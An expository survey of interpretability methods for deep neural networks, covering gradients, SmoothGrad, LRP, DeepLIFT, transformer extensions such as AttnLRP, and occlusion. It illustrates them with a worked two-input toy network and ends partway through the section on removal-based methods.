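# Interpreting deep neural networks: methods that show what drives a prediction

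## Explaining a single prediction: the basic ideas

Interpreting a deep neural network means finding out what in the input or inside the trained network produced a given output. The network learns its task from examples rather than written rules, and it can label a photograph "tabby cat" or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" without giving a reason that a person could read. Interpretation methods try to supply one. Most of them give each pixel, word or measurement a number, called its attribution, for its share in one prediction, and then show the numbers as colours over the input. The result is called a heatmap or saliency map. A physician might use it to check whether a diagnosis rests on diseased tissue, and an engineer might use it to check whether a good test score comes from something irrelevant in the background of the photographs.

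The terminology is inconsistent. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on the subject, lists attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as words that the literature uses for the same thing. However, sensitivity and contribution are different things, and the distinction is important.

### Layers, units and scores

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier returns one number per class.

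A deep neural network consists of a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input, which feeds into the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit the labels on the training examples. The methods covered here analyze the trained network without changing its weights.

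A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nonlinear functions like this make networks hard to interpret. If every unit only added up weighted inputs, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and its coefficients would show the effect of each input. With ReLUs, a unit can be active for one photograph and output zero for another, so a weight that matters for the first prediction may have no effect on the second.

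The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, whose value is the class score (also called a logit). A final step, the softmax, turns the scores S into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). A heatmap of the score shows the evidence for a class taken alone, while a heatmap of the probability also shows what distinguishes the class from the others. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) presents heatmaps of both. For a photograph of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant, and their score heatmaps looked similar because the same features support each class. The probability heatmaps differed, and showed that the ears distinguished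 one kind from the others.

The other common quantity is the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. Software finds gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers and combines the rates of change along the way. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

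### Two senses of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for functions that are either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A deep network is usually too complicated even for the people who trained it to comprehend. They can inspect every weight and still not know why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat. Rudin's main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Outsiders can see only its inputs and outputs.

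The choice of method depends on how much access one has to the network. Someone who can only send in inputs and read outputs can cover part of an image and measure how the score changes, or fit a simple model to the outputs for many slightly altered inputs, as LIME does. Both approaches require being able to query the system freely. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, point out that sometimes only a fixed set of past decisions is available, and they found too little work on this case to review. Gradient methods require a network that one can differentiate, which in practice means having its weights. Methods that pass the prediction back layer by layer, dividing it among the units, need the activation of every unit along the way.

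More access to the network's internals allows faster methods. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced one small patch of the image at a time and recorded the change in the prediction, which took half an hour, one hour and five hours per image on three well-known networks. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass. But Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the slow methods measure actual changes in the output, whereas the result of a backward pass is hard to tie to any particular change.

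### One prediction, or the class in general

Asking why a network called a particular photograph a dog is different from asking what the network counts as a dog. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) reserve "explanation" for the features that contributed to one decision and use "interpretation" for translating an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at.

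Simonyan and colleagues used the same network to show a class in general and to explain a single photograph. For the class, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the class score. The result is an artificial picture in which several aspects of a dog, for example, appear together. The same procedure works for a unit deep inside the network. For the photograph, they computed the gradient of the class score with respect to its pixels and drew the gradient's size at each pixel. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) remark in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that an artificial picture of an ideal dog is of little help with a doubtful case, because it does not show which features of that case count for the prediction and which count against it.

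Averages over many cases can mislead too. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. Petal size is the feature that matters most over the whole collection. The explanations for single flowers also show how it matters. An *Iris setosa* is ruled out as versicolor because its petals are too small, and an *Iris virginica* because its petals are too large. These opposite reasons would tend to cancel in an average over all the flowers.

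### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a network detects cars, and someone computes the gradient of its score for one photograph. Large values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Montavon and colleagues point out that this answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", which is a question about sensitivity, but not the more basic "what makes this image a car?", which is about contribution. The difference shows in the sum of the squared gradients over all pixels, which measures how steeply the score changes around the photograph rather than how high the score is.

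Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by sensitivity, though both rankings are correct.

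Sensitivity is the right thing to know for someone who wants to change the outcome. A chemist deciding how to modify a promising compound is in that position, and so is an attacker looking for the smallest alteration that makes a network misread an image. Someone who wants to know why the network gave this answer for this input usually wants contributions. (Ancona and colleagues call the two "local" and "global" attribution, which is unlucky, because most writers use that pair of words for explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model.)

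### Compared with what?

The $105,000 figure assumes a comparison with investing nothing. If the comparison is instead with a person who has $100,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the first investment contributes nothing to the difference and the second accounts for all $10,000 of it. A contribution is always relative to a reference input, called the baseline, that stands for "feature absent".

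Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. Someone who says that ice caused an accident is comparing the icy road with the same road without ice. The paper therefore defines an attribution for input x relative to a baseline x′, as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction. A further requirement, completeness, is that these numbers add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output between the baseline and the input.

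For photographs they use a black image as the baseline, since networks tend to give it a score near zero. Other kinds of data have no such obvious baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, needed one for DNA sequences, where every position holds one of four letters and no letter means "nothing here". They used the average frequencies of the four letters or scrambled copies of the sequence. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against, and expect the answer to depend on knowledge of the subject. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the mean of the data, random training examples and blurred images as other common choices. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that these should be published with any heatmap. That seems right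 because, as the investment example shows, a contribution is incomplete without its baseline.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing of interest. A correct heatmap for an image the classifier labeled "wolf" because of the snow would highlight the snow, not the animal. Many viewers would think this heatmap was faulty. One that highlighted the muzzle would look much better but would misrepresent what drove the prediction.

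In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance one that a judge reads alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

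Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because they need the heatmap precisely when they don't know how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs.

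Sundararajan and colleagues also stress a practical difficulty. When a heatmap looks strange, the method may have failed, or it may be correctly showing that the network behaves strangely, and you can't tell which from the heatmap alone.

### From sensitivity analysis to 2017

The idea of explaining an output by changing its inputs is older than deep learning. Baehrens and colleagues relate their work to sensitivity analysis in statistics, which by the 1980s measured how far an estimate shifts when one removes a single data point. They also relate it to expert systems of the same period, whose designers explained a conclusion by leaving out pieces of evidence. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko applied omission to single predictions of trained classifiers, including neural networks, and a year later Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation.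 In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to large image networks, while Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. Guided backpropagation followed in 2014, layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, and LIME and Grad-CAM in 2016. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues published DeepLIFT, Sundararajan and colleagues published Integrated Gradients, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP. The field has not moved far from these methods. The six that Sarpong and Commey name when introducing the field in 2026 all date from 2015 to 2017.

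### A network small enough to check by hand

To compare the methods it helps to have a network with nothing hidden in it. Take two inputs and the function

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

One can picture a light meter under two lamps, with a dial that stops at 1. As a network, the function needs a single ReLU unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The unit has a weight of −1 on each input and a bias of 1. The output is 1 minus the unit's activation. Shrikumar and colleagues used this network, with both inputs at 1, to show where earlier methods fail. Sundararajan and colleagues used a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Here the input to explain is (1, 0.5), so that the two features have different values. The baseline is (0, 0), with both lamps off.

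| x₁ | x₂ | Activation of the ReLU unit | f(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first lamp alone would raise it by 1 and the second alone by 0.5, which adds up to 1.5, more than the actual increase. The methods give different answers for how much each lamp contributed to that increase, even though the function and every value are known.

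## Gradients and relevance passed back through the network

The fastest methods explain a prediction by sending a signal backwards through the network, from the class score to the pixels. Some send back rates of change, while others give each unit along the way a share of the score. The choice of method matters even in the example of the two lamps, where several of these methods assign both lamps a contribution of zero.

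### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model that only adds up weighted pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but very close to a given image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The weights w are the gradient. A colour pixel has three weights, one per colour channel, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's brightness in the heatmap.

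An entry in the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tested whether the bright pixels in gradient heatmaps lie on the object. A segmentation program started from each heatmap, extended the brightest region to pixels of similar colour and drew a box around the result. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked object locations. The network behind the heatmaps had seen only image labels, so its gradient carries information about where the object is.

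Taking the absolute values of gradients discards their sign. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) justifies this by noting that the sign often depends on the background. A ball has negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients if it is white on a dark one. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection. The paper also recommends capping the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the heatmap almost black. Such choices change the heatmap even though the network is the same.

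### Why the heatmaps are noisy

Plain gradient heatmaps are grainy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look irrelevant. The network may depend on those pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They added noise too faint to see to a photograph and tracked the gradient for one pixel as the image changed gradually from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient changed substantially.

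Depth may explain this. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. This happens because the signal travels along paths of active units, and the fraction of paths that are active for both inputs shrinks with every layer.

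Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this down. With suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. It therefore offers a possible explanation for the grain in a trained network's heatmap, but doesn't prove it.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

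M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here M_c is the gradient of the class score, n is the number of copies and σ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, so their comparison shows that the heatmaps look more coherent, which is a matter of plausibility. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to SmoothGrad itself. The added noise pushes some pixels outside their valid range, so the average includes gradients at images that could not exist.

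### Gradient times input, and saturation

A gradient measures sensitivity. A simple way to turn it into a contribution is to multiply it by the input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to the output. For a given input, each ReLU is either on, with a positive sum, or off. Once the units that are off are removed, the network only computes weighted sums. Without biases, these sums have no constant terms, so the output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the coefficients w are the gradient. Montavon and colleagues derive the same result from the property that f(tx) = t·f(x) for any t ≥ 0 in such a network, which means that doubling the input doubles the output.

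A bias can make the attributions from gradient times input jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the unit is off and x gets a contribution of 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias.

Multiplying by the input also makes heatmaps look sharper, partly because the edges of the photograph itself show through. A pixel with the value 0 can never get any credit. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

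The two-lamp example shows a more basic failure called saturation, in which an input can have a large effect overall but none at the point where we take the gradient. At the input (1, 0.5), the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and is off. Dimming either lamp slightly leaves the dial at 1, so both gradients are 0. Gradient times input therefore gives (0, 0), even though turning the lamps on raised the dial from 0 to 1.

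SmoothGrad barely helps here because it averages out fluctuations in the gradient close to the input, and the relevant change lies further away. With 15% noise on each lamp, fewer than one in a hundred noisy copies brings the total light below 1, where the dial starts to move, so the average gradient is about 0.009 for each lamp.

### Changing the backward step at a ReLU

Two well-known methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, get cleaner pictures by changing how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus proposed deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which input patterns excite a unit at any layer. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the ordinary gradient computation except at the ReLUs. The ordinary gradient computation passes a signal on if the ReLU was active during the prediction, whereas deconvolution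 passes it on if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes the signal on only if both conditions hold.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a drawback of both modified methods. They discard negative signals, which mean that a unit's activation counts against the class. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the methods can therefore fail to highlight evidence against a prediction. They also do not solve saturation. In the two-lamp network, the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1 because more activation lowers the output, and all three methods stop it there.

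A later variant, RectGrad, multiplies the ReLU's activation by the incoming signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this is meant to filter out irrelevant features that slightly activate a ReLU and so receive a gradient.

Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest heatmaps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but it seemed the worst at separating two objects in the same photograph. Its heatmaps also change little when random weights replace the learned ones. The section on testing heatmaps covers this failure.

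### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP sends the class score itself back through the network. The output unit for the chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its score, and the other output units start with zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, layer by layer, until all the relevance has reached the input.

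Under a conservation rule, the shares of relevance that a unit passes down must add up to the relevance it received. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. If every unit follows the rule, the relevances in each layer add up to the class score, and so do the pixel attributions.

Conservation alone doesn't say who gets how much. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's sum. If input i has activation aᵢ and the weight from i to unit j is wᵢⱼ, the contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and

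Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit's sum of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −1.

When contributions nearly cancel, the relevance shares can become very large. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule shrinks these shares by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With ε = 0.4, the shares become 6 and −5.8. They add up to 0.2, and the ε term absorbs the other 0.8. A larger ε makes the heatmap less noisy but conserves less of the relevance.

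A bias also contributes to the sum. Bach and colleagues treat it as an extra unit whose activation is always 1, and it receives a share of the relevance like any other unit. In the two-lamp network, the output is 1 − h, where h is the activation of the ReLU unit. At (1, 0.5), h is 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the bias. The bias therefore receives a relevance of 1 and the ReLU unit receives 0. The lamps' relevances are then (0, 0), even though LRP has conserved the total.

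In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) mention an alternative that divides a bias's relevance equally among the unit's other inputs. Under this rule, the ReLU unit in the two-lamp network gets a relevance of 1. The lamps contribute −1 and −0.5 to its sum of −0.5, and the bias contributes 1, so their shares of the relevance are 2, 1 and −2. Splitting the bias's −2 equally between the lamps leaves (1, 0), so changing how biases are treated moves the first lamp from no credit to all of it.

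### Different rules for different layers

Another family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, where α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. For the unit with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives 2 and 0, while setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives 4 and −2. Montavon and colleagues report that the second setting worked well on CaffeNet, an image network, while the first was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

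The first layer needs its own rules because its inputs are pixels. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and zero means that the unit detected nothing, whereas a pixel value of zero may mean black, which can be important evidence. The rule for pixels therefore takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, so a dark pixel can receive relevance for being dark. LRP also tends to spread relevance over too many units in fully connected layers, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. In practice, people mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, combines the epsilon rule for the fully connected output layer with the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers.

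If the heatmaps are still unsatisfactory, Montavon and colleagues advise trying more rules and choosing among them by a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how fast the score drops. This is sensible engineering, but rules chosen for doing well on a deletion test get no independent support from doing well on it again. Because the choice of rules varies, "we used LRP" is also an incomplete description of how someone made a heatmap.

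### The link to Taylor expansion

Some of the rules have a derivation behind them. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a constant plus a weighted sum of the distances from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point x̃, called a root point, the constant disappears and each input gets the term

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

A first-order Taylor expansion of a whole deep network usually accounts for only part of the output, because it leaves out the higher-order terms. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one unit at a time.

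The unit ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ − a₃) has an activation of 2 when all three inputs are 1. Scaling the two inputs with positive weights by 1/3 gives a root point, where the unit just reaches zero, since 2/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0. This lowers each of those inputs by 2/3 and leaves the third unchanged. Multiplying these decreases by the weights gives shares of 4/3, 2/3 and 0, which add up to the activation of 2. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the same shares.

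Repeating the step in the layer below requires assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor, which is only approximately true. The choice of root point also matters, because in this example it hides the third input, which was reducing the unit's activation. Ancona and colleagues object that deep Taylor decomposition assumes the input contains no negative evidence, and they found that this assumption failed on their tasks.

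Deep Taylor LRP gives more stable attributions than gradient-based methods. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the gradient switches abruptly from one input to the other where the two are equal, but Montavon and colleagues show that deep Taylor LRP shifts the relevance gradually. They found the same difference when they slid a handwritten digit across the image. The network's output changed little, yet the gradient-based attributions varied strongly, while those of deep Taylor LRP stayed fairly continuous.

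### DeepLIFT: comparing with a baseline

DeepLIFT also passes contributions back from layer to layer, but it divides up the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and record how much each unit changes. For each connection, they divide the contribution of a change by the size of the change to get a multiplier, which acts like a gradient over a finite distance. Multipliers combine along a path as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough to compute every input's contribution.

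Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or another function of a single value, the Rescale rule sets it to the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. In the two-lamp network, write z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ for the sum that enters the ReLU:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 0.5) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
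| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from each lamp to z is −1, from z to h it is −1 / −1.5 = 0.667, and from h to f it is −1, so their product is 0.667. Multiplying this by each lamp's change gives a contribution of 0.667 for the first lamp, which changed by 1, and 0.333 for the second, which changed by 0.5. These add up to 1, the full rise in the output, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness even though the gradient is zero here. DeepLIFT also removes the jump in attribution for ReLU(x − 10). With a baseline of 0, an input of 10.01 gets a contribution of 0.01.

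The Rescale rule can also miss an input's importance when its positive and negative contributions cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With inputs of 3 and 2 and a baseline of zeros, the first input contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU. The rule therefore assigns 0 to the first input and the full output of 2 to the second, even though the output depends on both. They proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative changes separately to expose such cancellation.

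### When three methods are one

These methods look quite different, but Ancona and colleagues showed that each can be written as the input (or its distance from the baseline) times a modified gradient. Only the slope used at each nonlinear function differs. If the function turns a sum z into g(z), and z̄ is the sum for the baseline, the slopes are:

- gradient times input: g′(z), the slope at the input;
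- epsilon-LRP: g(z) / z;
- DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule: (g(z) − g(z̄)) / (z − z̄).

For a ReLU, g(z)/z equals the gradient, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, apart from the small effect of ε. Sarpong and Commey state this only for networks without biases, but it also holds with biases, because neither method passes the biases' share on to the inputs. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros equals epsilon-LRP if the network has no biases and g(0) = 0, as for a ReLU. In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods give identical heatmaps, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

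The formulas also show where epsilon-LRP goes wrong. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function once common in neural networks, equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but g(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that with such functions, epsilon-LRP concentrated the attributions on a few features and failed to produce meaningful heatmaps.

DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies two computed values. One example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 1 at the input (2, 1). With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of 1, so the contributions total 2 instead of 1. Multiplications of this kind are common in today's language models.

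### What transformers break

A transformer, the usual design for language models, represents a text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers let each token collect information from others:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV.

The network computes three sets of vectors from the tokens: queries Q, keys K (each of length d) and values V. It compares the queries with the keys to get the attention weights A, and the output O for each token is the average of the values, weighted by A. Normalisation layers between these steps rescale each token's vector to a standard size.

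The basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input. Softmax is also a problem because it returns 1/N for each of N zeros, so part of its output doesn't come from its input. Normalisation causes the largest loss of relevance. Multiplying a vector by 1.01 barely changes its normalised version, so the gradient times the input sums to nearly zero, and more than 99% of the relevance goes to a constant term.

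*XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, so relevance flows through the values V but not through the queries or keys.

AttnLRP gives relevance to the queries and keys as well. Achtibat and colleagues use these rules:

- Where the network multiplies two computed numbers, each gets half of the relevance, since the product would be zero without either.
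- At a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ(output) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(output)). A hidden bias term absorbs the remainder.
- Normalisation layers and functions of a single value pass relevance through unchanged.

The methods were compared by replacing tokens or image patches with a baseline value, once in order of decreasing relevance and once in increasing order. A good ranking makes the model's output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two output curves, and higher is better.

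| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

The gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in the ordinary layers, accounts for nearly all of the gain on images. With it, CP-LRP scores almost as high as AttnLRP. On text both methods use the epsilon rule, so the difference between CP-LRP's 7.85 and AttnLRP's 10.93 is better evidence for the new attention rules. The next-best method on text, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass and at most two forward passes, whereas methods that remove tokens one by one need a forward pass for each token.

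As a by-product, AttnLRP gives every hidden unit a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues asked the small language model Phi-1.5 where the ice bear lives, and it answered "Arctic". A highly relevant unit in layer 17 responded to passages about cold. When they switched this unit off and strongly amplified another linked to sweets, the model answered that ice bears live in a candy store. Because they changed both units at once, the result shows that the units can steer the output, but not how much the first one contributed to "Arctic".

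### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Later work has found gaps in how LRP treats transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the ordinary layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that existing LRP methods violate conservation because they assign no relevance to the signals that encode each token's position in the text.

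A more fundamental objection to the half-and-half rule for products is that its explanation can change with the order of multiplication, even when the function stays the same. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. To test this on a trained model, the researchers built two attention networks without a softmax that shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. On images of handwritten digits, the AttnLRP attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where identical explanations would give 1.

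They also compared AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and records the change in the output. They used BERT, an older language model, on sentences from film reviews. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22, compared with 0.52 for the simpler CP-LRP. They attribute the lower correlation to the softmax rule, particularly in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, however, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

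It's hard to tell from these results which method is better. In a removal test like the one Achtibat and colleagues used, AttnLRP scored slightly higher on the short sentences (0.83 against 0.79), and CP-LRP scored higher on the longer reviews (6.75 against 6.36). Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. In the example with three factors, it gives each input 24, a total of 72 for an output of 24, so no method that satisfies completeness could match it. The dependence on the order of multiplication seems the more serious finding, because it doesn't rest on any choice of test.

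Other researchers have been making LRP easier to apply to new network designs. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses the conservation rule as a guide to extend LRP to Mamba models, an alternative to transformers for long sequences. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that software records during a prediction, instead of to whole layers, so researchers don't have to write a new version of LRP by hand for each type of network.

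Two papers from 2026 use AttnLRP within larger methods. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevances over many samples to score how strongly a forecast depends on each input variable. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes each token's relevance while a model that handles both images and text produces its answer, to reduce made-up content. This method leaves out the relevance of biases on the grounds that they carry no information about the input. This simplification is often reasonable, but in the two-lamp network the entire output came from the bias.

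## Removing parts of the input

The methods in the previous section work backwards through the network, so they need its weights. A more direct approach is to remove part of the input, run the network again and record how much the score falls. This only requires being able to query the network, but every removal takes another run. The user also has to choose what to put in the gap, since every pixel in a photograph must have some value.

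### Occlusion with a sliding patch

Occlusion covers one square of the image, records the drop in the class score or probability, moves the square by a few pixels and repeats. A heatmap shows the drop at each position. In one photograph from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". The network's top prediction became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

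*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a square of 64 by 64 pixels that moved 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, or 21² = 441 runs of the network. Moving the square one pixel at a time would take 161² = 25,921 runs. The size of the square also affects how sharp or smooth the heatmap is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and chose 35 as a compromise.

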